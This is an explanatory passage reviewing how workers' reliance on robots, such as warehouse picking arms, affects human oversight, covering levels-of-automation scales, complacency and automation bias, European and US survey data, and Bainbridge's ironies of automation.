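# Human Reliance on Robots and Its Effect on Human Oversight

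## What it means to rely on a robot and to oversee it

Robots now share work with people in warehouses, factories and hospitals, and on farms and public roads. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically on them with some independence, so self-driving vehicles count as robots. Because robots sometimes fail, employers often keep an operator, a person who works with the robot, supervises it or can take over from it. Human oversight is the operator's ability to notice that the robot is going wrong, understand why, and correct or stop it in time. People have worried for decades that reliance might weaken this ability. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, who usually remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

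A warehouse could use a robot arm in three ways to move goods from storage bins into shipping boxes. The *assisting arm* supports and steadies a heavy item while a worker guides it into the box. The *watched arm* finds, grips and packs items by itself, and a worker stands beside it with a stop button. The *unattended arm* does the same work with nobody nearby. When it cannot grip or identify an item, it sends a request to a worker at a remote screen.

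### Automation, reliance and dependence

"Degree of reliance" can refer to how much the robot does, how much the worker depends on it, or whether the warehouse could manage without it. These do not always change together, so the unattended arm may involve more reliance than the assisting one in one sense but not in another.

A machine's degree of automation is how much of a task it does. Engineers and managers set it when they build and configure the arm. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the degree can rise when the machine does more within one stage of a task or when it takes on later stages as well. An alarm that names a specific fault has a higher degree than a general warning light, and a system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

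An operator relies on a robot by letting it do a task, or by acting on its output, without doing or checking the work themselves. For example, two workers, Ana and Ben, might each oversee an identical robot arm that packs orders. Ana compares each item with the order before the box closes. Ben labels parcels and looks up only when the arm stops. Both arms are equally automated, but Ben relies on his far more than Ana does on hers.

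People depend on a machine when their work cannot go on acceptably without it. The assisting arm can create complete dependence if the goods weigh 60 kilograms, even though it does less of the task than the watched or unattended arm. An unattended arm creates very little dependence if it runs alongside a dozen human pickers who could take over its orders. Dependence also varies by task. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* takes from the theorist Castelfranchi the idea that an agent may depend on another for one task and remain autonomous from it in others. A warehouse might depend on its arms for lifting but not for labelling.

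Automation, reliance and dependence are linked. Retzer and Niessen (2026), in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, point out that a fully remote-controlled robot needs its operator throughout the task, whereas a delivery robot can work between orders without human oversight. A higher degree of automation therefore makes heavier reliance possible, but does not determine how much any worker relies on the robot. Reliance can become dependence if a firm stops training people to pick by hand. These distinctions matter when interpreting surveys, because a respondent who expects to "rely heavily" on a robot could mean any of the three.

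### Trust, overreliance and underuse

Trust is an attitude towards a machine, roughly a belief that it will do its job well, while reliance is behaviour. Other things being equal, people who trust a machine more are more likely to leave it unchecked. But Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that other work can pull attention away from a machine even when trust is low. Ben may distrust his robot arm and still have no time to watch it. A worker may also check an arm she trusts completely because her warehouse requires it.

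Merritt and colleagues also offer some evidence that the two differ. They asked 475 online respondents about their attitudes to machines, then how often they would check an automated system in various imagined situations with a high workload. Attitudes towards monitoring predicted the answers (a correlation of −0.42 with low checking), even after accounting for a general propensity to trust machines. This evidence is modest because people may not do on a shift what they say they would do in an imagined situation.

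Overreliance is relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. Underuse is relying on it too little, as when a worker repacks every box by hand after a highly accurate robot arm has filled it. She wastes the arm's work and may add mistakes of her own. Judging whether someone relies on a machine too much or too little requires some idea of how well it performs and the consequences of its failures.

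Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants. Merritt and colleagues report that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs badly as a result. Some researchers object to the third part because, if two workers checked equally little, only the unlucky one would count as complacent. An alternative view avoids this problem by holding that researchers should compare how often a person checks with an optimal rate.

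The optimal rate of checking depends on the chance that a pick is wrong (*p*), the harm from an undetected mistake, measured in lost time (*L*), and the time taken by a check that always catches it (*c*). A check is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose the watched arm packs the wrong item once in 1,000 picks, a check takes five seconds, and an undetected mistake takes 20 minutes to put right. A check then saves 1.2 seconds on average, so checking every pick is a poor use of time. If the warehouse ships medicines and a mistake does harm equivalent to ten hours of lost time, the average saving is 36 seconds, and skipping checks is complacent. In practice, *p* can change without warning, for example when a supplier alters its packaging, so a worker needs to make some checks just to find out whether the old error rate still holds.

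Automation bias is a related problem that arises with machines that give advice. It is the tendency to let the machine's recommendation stand in for a proper look at the available information. It can lead to a *commission error*, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation. An *omission error* is a failure to act when action was necessary. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three routes to a commission error:

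- The person does not look at the other information, or looks at only part of it. This is close to complacency.
- The person sees information that contradicts the machine and discounts it.
- The person looks at the contradictory information without taking it in.

The distinction matters in practice because more prompts to check might help somebody who never looked at the order list, but would do little for somebody who read it and trusted the arm anyway.

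### Scales of automation and robot autonomy

Later studies describe their machines with a few standard scales. The best known comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never meant them as a guide to design. The scale has ten levels, now usually given as follows.

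| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option, which the person may reject |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
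| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without any human part |

A single number for a machine's level of automation doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A machine can have a different level of automation at each stage. Researchers have since applied this scheme to robots outside industry, including farm machines in *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*.

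The assisting arm is at level 1 for decisions, because the worker chooses what to move and where. It contributes almost entirely to the action stage. The watched and unattended arms both cover all four stages. The watched arm is at level 6 if it displays its next pick and pauses so that the worker can object, and closest to level 7 if it just picks in plain view. The unattended arm contacts a person only when its program calls for it, which puts it near level 9, though the match is imperfect because the remote worker receives a decision to make as well as a report.

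Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, adapted the idea to robots. Their ten levels run from manual work to full autonomy, based on how much the person and the robot each sense, plan and act. The assisting arm comes closest to their "assisted teleoperation", although its worker guides it by hand rather than from a distance. The watched arm fits "shared control with human initiative", in which the robot does the task while the person monitors it and may step in. The unattended arm fits "shared control with robot initiative", in which the robot prompts the person for help when it has difficulty.

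The watched and unattended arms are thus next to each other on this scale, and their picking may be identical. The large difference for oversight is in who or what has to notice a problem. A worker beside the watched arm can see it put shampoo in a box meant for conditioner. The unattended arm signals for help only if its software detects a problem, and the software may not detect one when the arm has a firm grip on the wrong bottle.

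*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* makes a similar complaint about one-dimensional scales in general, including the one by Beer and colleagues, because they reduce autonomy to the amount of human involvement. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of medical robots, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what its software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and can override the system. In such a report, the watched and unattended arms would match in physical abilities but differ in their need for continuous input. A level alone does not show how well anyone can oversee the machine, though levels remain useful as shorthand. Research on cars uses its own set of levels.

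### What oversight requires

Oversight breaks down into four capacities: monitoring, vigilance, retained skill and timely intervention. A person can have some of them and lack others.

Monitoring is checking what the machine is doing and whether it is right. A worker monitoring the arm looks at both the item and the order, because the arm can move smoothly with the wrong item. Reliance might weaken monitoring by making each check seem unnecessary. Vigilance is staying ready to detect rare events over a long watch. A worker may check carefully for ten minutes and miss an error in the third hour, and a machine that seldom fails gives her few events to keep her alert.

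Retained skill is the ability to do or direct the task without the machine's help. A worker who stops a faulty robot arm may have to choose a grip for a fragile item or finish the order by hand. If the arm has done the picking for two years, she may have lost these skills through disuse, which researchers call skill decay. Timely intervention means choosing the right correction and making it before harm occurs. It can be a takeover, in which the operator resumes control from the machine, or a simpler act such as pressing the stop button. If relying on the robot has left the operator with little idea of the current state of the task, she may make the right correction too late.

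Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A worker with good situation awareness sees that a box is leaning, understands that the robot arm has gripped it off-centre, and expects it to fall on the next turn. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people find it hard to notice a failure and take back control after a machine has been doing the task. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to a loss of both situation awareness and manual skill.

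A change in the robot can mean that people need less of one capacity and more of another. The unattended arm requires less vigilance because people don't have to watch it for long periods. But the remote worker who answers a request has not seen what led up to it. She must work out the situation from a camera image, perhaps while other arms are waiting.

### What the evidence can measure

No single kind of study covers all of this. Surveys and interviews can record what people expect, want and believe about robots, but they do not measure reliance or oversight directly. In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe whether people check a system's output. In the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used, each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore see whether a participant had looked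 at the readings needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it. Where the information is always in view, eye tracking can show what a person looked at, although a glance at a display does not prove that the person understood it.

Driving studies can measure how quickly and how well a driver takes over from the automation. In studies of skill, people perform a task without the machine, ideally both before and after a period of relying on it. Accident investigations show how failures combine in real work, but because they start from cases that went wrong, they cannot establish how often similar reliance did no harm. Workplace observation covers ordinary shifts, in which serious failures may be too rare to see. Trials can test whether a change in training or design improves performance, but usually over a much shorter period than a working life.

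Much of the best evidence concerns aircraft, control rooms, cars and clinical software. It is relevant to robots because the person's task is often similar: they must divide their attention between a mostly reliable machine and other work, then act when the machine fails. Researchers disagree about whether robots are a kind of automation. Beer, Fisk and Rogers argue in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* that mobility, physical manipulation and social interaction set robots apart, but they conclude that research on robots and research on automation can inform each other. Robots count as automation if the term is defined broadly, as any machine or software that does a task a person would otherwise do.

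Differences between robots and other automation still limit which findings carry over. A robot can injure the person supervising it, and it may work in a cluttered space where its errors take many forms. Beer and colleagues also expect service robots to deal with people who have little or no formal training, so results from professional pilots may not hold for them. Even within a single industry, laboratory findings may not hold in the workplace. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance. An effect found in a cockpit or among students at a simulated control panel is therefore a reason to expect a similar effect with a warehouse arm, but studies of robots are needed to measure its size there.

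## Surveys of how far people expect to rely on robots at work

Pollsters do not appear to have asked a representative sample of workers whether they expect to rely partly or fully on robots in their own jobs. They have instead asked whether a robot could do the respondent's job, whether robots will take jobs in general, and how much people want machines to make decisions alone. Most people who think a machine could do their work think it could do only part of it, and large majorities want limits on automated decisions. These answers give a rough picture of expected reliance, but they are weak evidence of how people will behave alongside robots.

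### Whether a robot could do the job

The closest question comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's series of public-opinion surveys, which asked people in 2014 and 2017 whether a robot could do their current job entirely, mostly, partially or not at all. The 2014 wave covered 27,801 people in 28 member states, according to *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015), published by the robotics news site Robohub. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 36% thought a robot could do their job, and only 4% thought it could replace them fully. Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics* says the larger group thought robots would be able to do their jobs "at least partially", so the 36% seems to combine the "entirely", "mostly" and "partially" answers. If so,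 about eight in nine of that group thought a robot could do some or most of their job, but not all of it.

The 2017 wave added artificial intelligence (AI) to the question about robots. The polling company TNS opinion did the interviews between 18 and 27 March 2017 for the European Parliament and the European Commission, according to GESIS's *Eurobarometer 87.1 (ZA6861, March 2017)*, the archive record for the data. Vasilescu, Serban and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers in *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* and found that 48% thought a robot or AI could do their current job in future. They counted "entirely", "mostly" and "partially" as yes, so their figures do not show how many people thought a machine could do their whole job.

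A more recent official survey also separates partial from complete takeover of a job, but it covers only AI. Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026) reports that 41% of people in paid work in 2025 thought AI could do part of their job, and 4% expected it to take over completely.

| Survey | Technology in the question | Could do at least part of the job | Could do all of it |
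|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 2014 | Robots | 36% | 4% |
| European Union, 2017 | Robots or AI | 48% | Not separated |
| Netherlands, 2025 | AI | 45% | 4% |

The 2014 survey asked about a robot and the 2017 survey asked about "a robot or AI", so the 12-point difference between the first two rows shouldn't be read as a rise. Someone who works at a desk might have said no in 2014 and yes in 2017 without having changed their mind. Belief in full replacement was equally rare in the first and last rows, at 4%, though the surveys were eleven years apart. But one survey covered the whole EU and asked about robots, while the other covered one country and asked about AI, so the match could be a coincidence.

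In 2017, the share of respondents who thought a robot or AI could do their job varied widely between countries. Vasilescu and colleagues found that it was highest in Bulgaria (62%), followed by Austria (60%), Poland (58%) and Romania (57%). It was lowest in Malta (31%), just below the United Kingdom (32%) and France (36%). Eurobarometer's table of sampling error gives a margin of about four percentage points either way for a sample of 500, so Malta and the United Kingdom could easily swap places. The gap between Bulgaria and Malta is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

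Vasilescu and colleagues suggest that the national differences may reflect the kinds of jobs in each country, since repetitive work is easier to automate. Their results by occupation offer only thin support for this, though they point out that manual workers had the highest share of yes answers. The share was 51.0% among manual workers and 50.8% among white-collar workers below management, a negligible difference. Managers (41.9%) and the self-employed (41.5%) were less likely to say yes. Education made little difference, with 48.1% of people with the least schooling saying yes and 45.2% of those with the most, even though the research that Vasilescu and colleagues review puts the risk of automation much higher for low-skilled workers. People's answers therefore don't match the estimated risk of automation in their jobs very closely.

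Age mattered more, with the share falling steadily from 55.6% of workers aged 15 to 24 to 33.9% of those aged 65 or over. Vasilescu and colleagues attribute this to young people's greater exposure to new technology. A simpler possible explanation is that the question was about the future, and older workers have fewer working years left in which robots could enter their jobs.

In the Dutch survey, people who used AI at work were more likely to think it could do at least part of their job (56%) than people who did not use it (37%). Using AI may have taught people what it can do, or the people whose tasks suited it best may have adopted it first. A single survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

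The main weakness of all these questions is the word "partly". In the warehouse from the previous section, the worker assisted by a robotic arm and the worker who watches one could both truthfully say that a robot does part of their job. But the first controls each movement, while the second has to notice when the robot goes wrong. "Partly" is the most common yes answer, and it covers nearly every arrangement in which human oversight matters.

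The word "partially" is even vaguer when a question is about jobs in general. *Career anxiety in the age of artificial intelligence* asked university students in Bangladesh whether AI could one day replace human jobs "fully", "partially" or not at all. A student who answered "partially" could have meant part of every job or all of some jobs.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

People are much more likely to predict that machines will replace workers in general than that machines will replace them personally. *Debating the Future of Work*, a study of Spanish workers' attitudes, reports that 65% of workers in a 2015 US survey by the Pew Research Center expected robots and computers to replace a large proportion of human labour. In the same survey, 80% expected their own jobs to continue and to change little over the next 50 years.

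A 2026 survey of Americans by Breakwater Strategy, an advisory firm, and the polling company YouGov found the same pattern. Semafor reported in July that respondents thought robots would start taking people's jobs within five years, but not their own. Steve Weber, a Breakwater partner, told Semafor that robotics still felt "a little bit distant" to people. The article gives no percentages or exact wording for the job questions, so it doesn't show how large the gap was.

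In polls about AI, more people expect job losses across the country than expect to lose their own jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June and found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Pittsburgh Robotics Network's *Americans See Promise in Robotics* (2025) reports that only 12% of respondents in a national survey believed AI would displace their own jobs. This figure fits the general pattern but deserves less weight than Pew's, because the network is an industry group with an interest in reassuring news about robots.

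These polls compare different groups of people, but the 2017 Eurobarometer data allow a comparison within one group. Vasilescu and colleagues found that 72.6% of respondents who said a robot could not do their work still agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, compared with about 76% of all respondents. Feeling safe in one's own job therefore made very little difference to fear about jobs in general.

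The two beliefs can both be accurate, although some of the gap between them may be wishful thinking. If robots took over 50 of the 200 jobs in a warehouse, all 200 workers could have correctly predicted that robots would replace many people, and 150 could have correctly predicted that they would keep their own jobs. The gap is evidence of bias only if fewer people expect to lose their jobs than actually lose them. Five-year forecasts are also hard to compare with 50-year ones, and many of the workers Pew asked in 2015 to look 50 years ahead expected to have retired long before then.

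Such expectations are hard to judge. *Debating the Future of Work* describes a survey for the German Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs in which 13% of employees thought a machine was likely to replace their work. The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn put the risk of automation in Germany at a similar 12%. The workers therefore seem well calibrated as a group, though the similar figures don't show that those who expected to be replaced were those at risk, and the 12% estimate is itself a forecast.

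Job loss is less relevant to human oversight than changes in the work of people who keep their jobs, because a worker whose job disappears has nothing left to oversee. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong et al., 2024), a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closer to addressing these changes. It covered more than 9,000 workers in nine countries and found that more of them expected technologies such as robots and AI to improve their safety, pay and autonomy at work than expected harm. These answers are evidence of whether workers welcome the technologies, but they don't show how much of the work the workers would hand over.

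Statistics Netherlands found that 64% of adults thought AI would cause a decline in the knowledge and skills of the workforce, and another 23% answered "maybe". Far fewer (41%) expected AI to replace certain unsafe jobs. The belief about skills matters for oversight, which depends partly on people keeping their skills. However, the question was about the workforce as a whole, and people may be as optimistic about their own skills as they are about their own jobs.

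### How much control people want to keep

Eurobarometer asked about workplace robots again in *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) but dropped the question about the respondent's own job. The survey covers attitudes to robots and AI and the rules people want for them. The Verian Group interviewed 26,415 people in the 27 EU member states between 25 April and 22 May 2024, at the request of the European Commission's department for employment and social affairs.

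Of those interviewed, 62% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively and 32% negatively. Most (84%) agreed that robots and AI require careful management, down from 88% in 2017. In 2012 and 2014, when the question covered only robots, 91% and 89% agreed. Agreement in 2024 ranged from 97% in Finland and 95% in Sweden to 76% in Croatia and 67% in Romania.

People can view robots positively and still want them carefully managed. Finland, Sweden and Denmark had the highest shares of people with a positive view of workplace robots and AI, and were also among the countries with the strongest support for careful management. The pattern recurs across sectors. Public-sector workers were more likely than farm, forestry and fishing workers to call the technologies good for society (72% against 55%) and to want them carefully managed (88% against 78%).

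The statement is very easy to agree with, though, because it doesn't specify who should do the managing or how. A respondent could have been thinking of a government safety standard, an annual inspection by the employer, or a worker ready to press the stop button. Only the last involves an operator overseeing a robot as it works.

Interviewers also asked how important various rules for digital technologies in the workplace would be. Of the respondents, 74% considered it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making, including 40% who called it very important, while 19% said it was not important. Support was highest in Austria and Luxembourg (both 85%) and lowest in Portugal (61%), Bulgaria (64%) and Cyprus (65%).

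Taken literally, this would rule out the unattended arm in the warehouse, which chooses what to grip without anyone's approval, but probably few respondents meant that. The other rules in the list dealt with workers' privacy, employee monitoring and the use of software in personnel decisions, and an earlier question had asked about hiring, assessing and firing workers. Someone who had just considered dismissal by a computer program might well want to ban fully automated decisions without objecting to a robot that decides how to pick up a bottle.

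Eurobarometer found that 43% of people had a positive view of using digital technologies to gather additional information about job applicants, 36% of using them to select applicants, and 16% of using them to fire workers automatically. *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, a reanalysis of the 2024 data, concludes that attitudes vary systematically with how much decision authority people would hand to the algorithm.

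The steps resemble the stages of automation in the previous section, but the harm to the person affected grows along with the machine's authority. Being fired is worse than having a stranger read one's online profile, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A fair test would keep the stakes the same and vary only the authority, for example by asking about software that recommends a dismissal and software that carries one out. Attitudes to personnel software may also differ from attitudes to robots. People readily accepted digital technologies for some purposes, with 67% in favour of using them to improve workers' safety and security.

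Shao and colleagues (2025) measured preferred control more directly in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a study from Stanford University. They asked 1,500 US workers about tasks from their own occupations and recorded the answers on what they called the Human Agency Scale. It has five levels:

- H1: the AI agent does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do the task well.
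- H3: the person and the agent work as equal partners.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the task depends on continuous human involvement.

The scale runs opposite to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, so a higher score means more human control. Workers most often preferred H3, which was the top choice in just under half of the occupations. This agrees with the surveys in which far more people chose "partly" than "completely", and it improves on them because workers answered about each task separately.

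The study covered software agents and excluded physical work, so it is at best an indirect guide to preferences about robots. A bookkeeper can undo an agent's mistakes in a shared spreadsheet, but a picker handling a heavy box with a robot arm may not be able to undo the arm's mistakes. "Equal partnership" also does not specify how the work is divided. Ana and Ben, who check their robot arms at very different rates, might both describe their robot as an equal partner.

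The most relevant study of robots themselves is also the smallest. Retzer and Niessen interviewed 20 workers about the robots they expected to work with in future, and found that the workers expected only limited autonomy. That makes the Stanford result somewhat more plausible for physical work. Interviews suit this subject because a researcher can ask what a worker means by autonomy, which a tick-box survey doesn't allow. But 20 people are too few to show how common any view is, and workers may expect limited autonomy simply because current robots are limited. Workers who expect robots to need help also may not want to provide it themselves.

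### Robots in surgery and in public places

In a survey question, "robot surgery" can refer to arrangements that put very different demands on the surgeon's oversight, so the meaning of the answers depends heavily on the robot's role in the question. In many robot-assisted operations, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console and the machine carries out the surgeon's movements. An autonomous surgical robot would plan and perform some or all of the operation itself.

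In 2016 the British Science Association asked the British public which jobs they would trust robots to do. Robohub reports that 53% would not trust robots to perform surgery. This is most naturally read as surgery by a robot operating by itself, so somebody who said no might still agree to an operation in which a surgeon controlled the robot's every movement. The 2024 Eurobarometer interviewers, by contrast, told respondents that robots often work together with a human, and mentioned robots that "can perform surgery together with a surgeon". A majority viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, although that question was about workplaces in general, not operating theatres.

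Both polls also questioned the general public. Most respondents were presumably thinking as possible patients, and few would ever supervise a surgical robot. Surgeons and theatre nurses might answer differently because they would be responsible for noticing the robot's mistakes. A clearer survey would ask members of each group about three cases: a robot that only transmits the surgeon's movements, a robot that performs one step while the surgeon watches, and a robot that operates with no surgeon in the room. A drop in support between the first and second cases would show reluctance to let a robot perform a step on its own. A drop between the second and third would show how much people value having a surgeon there to intervene.

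Attitudes to vehicles also depend on who would suffer if the machine failed. In the British poll, 62% would not trust robots to fly commercial aircraft and 49% would not trust them to drive public buses. But 48% wanted robots to fly unmanned search and rescue missions, and 70% wanted them to monitor crops. In the 2014 Eurobarometer, according to Robohub, 35% said they would feel comfortable travelling in an autonomous car, while 42% were comfortable with one carrying goods.

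In the Breakwater and YouGov poll, most Americans were comfortable with robots in the stock rooms and loading docks of grocery shops, where customers do not see them, but only 39% were comfortable with robots in the self-checkout area. These results mainly reflect the views of shoppers, so an employer can learn almost nothing from them about the staff who share the stock room with the robots. The reliance and oversight of these workers matter most, but they are a small minority in any poll of the general public, and their answers barely affect the overall figures.

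### Why none of these answers measures reliance

A person can accept any one of the statements "A robot could do my job", "I would prefer a robot to do it" and "I expect to rely on a robot" while rejecting the other two. The first is a judgement about technology, the second is a wish, and the third is a prediction that depends heavily on what an employer will buy.

A picker whose warehouse has just ordered a dozen human-supervised robot arms may think no robot could do her job properly, because she has seen them crush fruit. She may prefer to keep packing by hand but still expect to rely on a robot from next spring, because her manager has told her she will. A picker at a small family warehouse may believe a robot could do everything he does, and may even want one, but expect never to see one because his employer cannot afford it. If a survey covered only whether a robot could do their jobs,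 he would appear closer to relying on robots than she would.

National figures suggest that people's comfort with robots at work does not always match their belief that a robot could do their job. In Austria, 49% of people in 2014 said they would feel comfortable with a robot assistant at work, while 60% of workers in 2017 thought a robot or AI could do their job. In Malta the order was reversed, with 42% comfortable and 31% thinking a robot or AI could do their job. The questions went to different groups three years apart, so the exact differences mean little.

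In a single 2024 survey, 80% of respondents in Finland had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, but only 32% agreed that these technologies can be used to make accurate decisions at work, the lowest share in the EU. Many Finns evidently welcome these technologies at work but doubt their accuracy in making decisions. The two views are consistent if they expect people to keep making the decisions.

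Even the bodies that commission surveys can blur the distinction between believing robots can do something and supporting their use. *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a European Commission press release on the 2024 results, states that a majority "supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work". The nearest item in the questionnaire was the statement that robots and AI "can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace". The 53% who agreed could have thought this possible without supporting it. When asked about rules, 74% of the same respondents thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making.

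The definition of "robot" also changes between surveys. In 2017, Eurobarometer described robots as machines that assist people in everyday tasks without constant guidance. Its 2024 definition covered machines that do tasks normally done by humans, and gave automatic supermarket tills as an example. A self-checkout barely acts on its surroundings, and many people would not call it a robot. Respondents who pictured one may have judged robots by whether they like scanning their own shopping.

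Better wording could solve some of these problems. Researchers could name a particular machine, describe what it does without human help, and ask about a typical week within a fixed period. They could ask separately how much of the machine's work the respondent expects to check, and whether the work could continue if the machine broke down. Such questions would distinguish Ana from Ben, which the word "partly" cannot do, and would also separate reliance from dependence.

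But they would still record what people say about themselves. A worker may sincerely expect to check every box, then stop checking after a month without an error. Expectations can also change once people use a robot. In the 2014 Eurobarometer, 82% of people who had used a robot had a positive view of robots, against 60% of those who had not. Only about one in seven had used one, so most respondents were predicting how they would feel about a machine they had never worked with. None of the surveys included observations of workers with robots, so they cannot show whether those who wanted the most control exercised it.

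## Theories of why reliance weakens oversight

Workers who want to keep control of a robot may still lose the ability to do so. Bainbridge's explanation, the best known, is that people lose skill and up-to-date knowledge of a task when a machine does it for them. Later researchers emphasized attention more, since a person with other work to do tends to look away from a machine that seldom fails. The opposite view, that relief from routine work leaves people more attention for oversight, also has some support. Even where oversight gets worse, fewer errors may get through because a better machine makes fewer of them.

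### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about control rooms in process industries. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to eliminate human error, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). Bainbridge's paper was one of several that explained why removing operators would make matters worse.

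Her argument begins with the designer, who automates whatever can be automated and leaves the rest to the operator. In the warehouse, the robot arm packs ordinary boxes and bottles, while the worker watching it handles torn bags, leaking bottles and items the arm cannot recognise. The worker also has to notice when the arm goes wrong and take over.

An operator's manual skill fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators moved a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

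Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reports a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later operators would not have. If a warehouse's supervisors are all former pickers, oversight might therefore decline little until they retire.

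The operator also needs to know what is happening now. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from a machine immediately doesn't have that time.

Monitoring the machine doesn't solve these problems, because people can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log may not help either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the machine decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

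The operator therefore takes over with less skill than before, at a time when something has already gone wrong and the job demands the most skill. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

The argument is strongest for machines that cannot safely stop when something goes wrong. Bainbridge accepts automatic shutdown as the obvious solution where it is simple and cheap. A warehouse arm can often stop for ten minutes while a worker finds out what happened, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The argument also assumes that operators get little practice. Bainbridge notes that frequent alarms would give them plenty, so an arm that needs help forty times a shift may damage its operator's skills less than one that needs help twice a year. Her paper gives reasons to expect skills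 to decline but does not estimate how fast, which later studies of pilots and doctors have tried to measure.

### Attention and how much checking is enough

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Ben has to attach the parcel labels himself, but the arm will keep picking whether or not he watches it, so he pays attention to the labels.

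This can happen in Ben's first week, before he has lost any skill. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an early experiment that supports the attention account, with results that loss of skill cannot explain. Participants became worse at detecting faults when they had two other tasks to do by hand while automation did the monitoring, but not when supervising the automation was their only task.

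However, heavy workloads do not always make people rely more on a machine. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people left most task assignment to a computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She takes this to show that people's beliefs about the computer's abilities are important. Ben might watch his robot arm more closely on a busy day if he thought it would struggle with the extra orders.

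It may also be wrong to call Ben complacent. Each check takes time, so checking a highly reliable arm less often can be sensible. A drop in the share of errors that people catch is therefore not enough to show complacency. Researchers also need to work out how much checking would have been best, given the machine's error rate, the harm from a missed error and the value of the operator's other work.

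Ben still needs to check some picks to notice a change in the arm's error rate, and how often he checks determines how many mistakes get through before he catches one. Suppose he inspects one pick in 50, chosen at random, and always spots a wrong item when he inspects it. If the arm starts making mistakes, an average of 49 wrong items will leave the warehouse before he catches one. If he inspects one in five, the average is four. These averages are the same whether the arm errs once in 20 picks or once in 1,000, although rarer errors take longer to accumulate.

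A manager could therefore set the rate by deciding how many wrong items the warehouse could acceptably send out before anyone discovers the problem. That number would have to be lower for medicines than for shampoo, where 49 wrong bottles might be acceptable.

### Whether relief from routine work helps

More reliance on a robot might instead improve oversight of the whole operation by freeing the operator to think. A worker who no longer has to lift each item during routine picking could compare it with the order, spot a damaged shelf or plan for a late delivery.

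Research that Bainbridge describes partly supports this idea. In a 1981 study, Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. They suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilot to think about other things. In another study from that year, Ephrath and Young found that manual control worked better for a single simple control task, while an autopilot worked better in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge infers that help from a machine is most useful when the workload is high.

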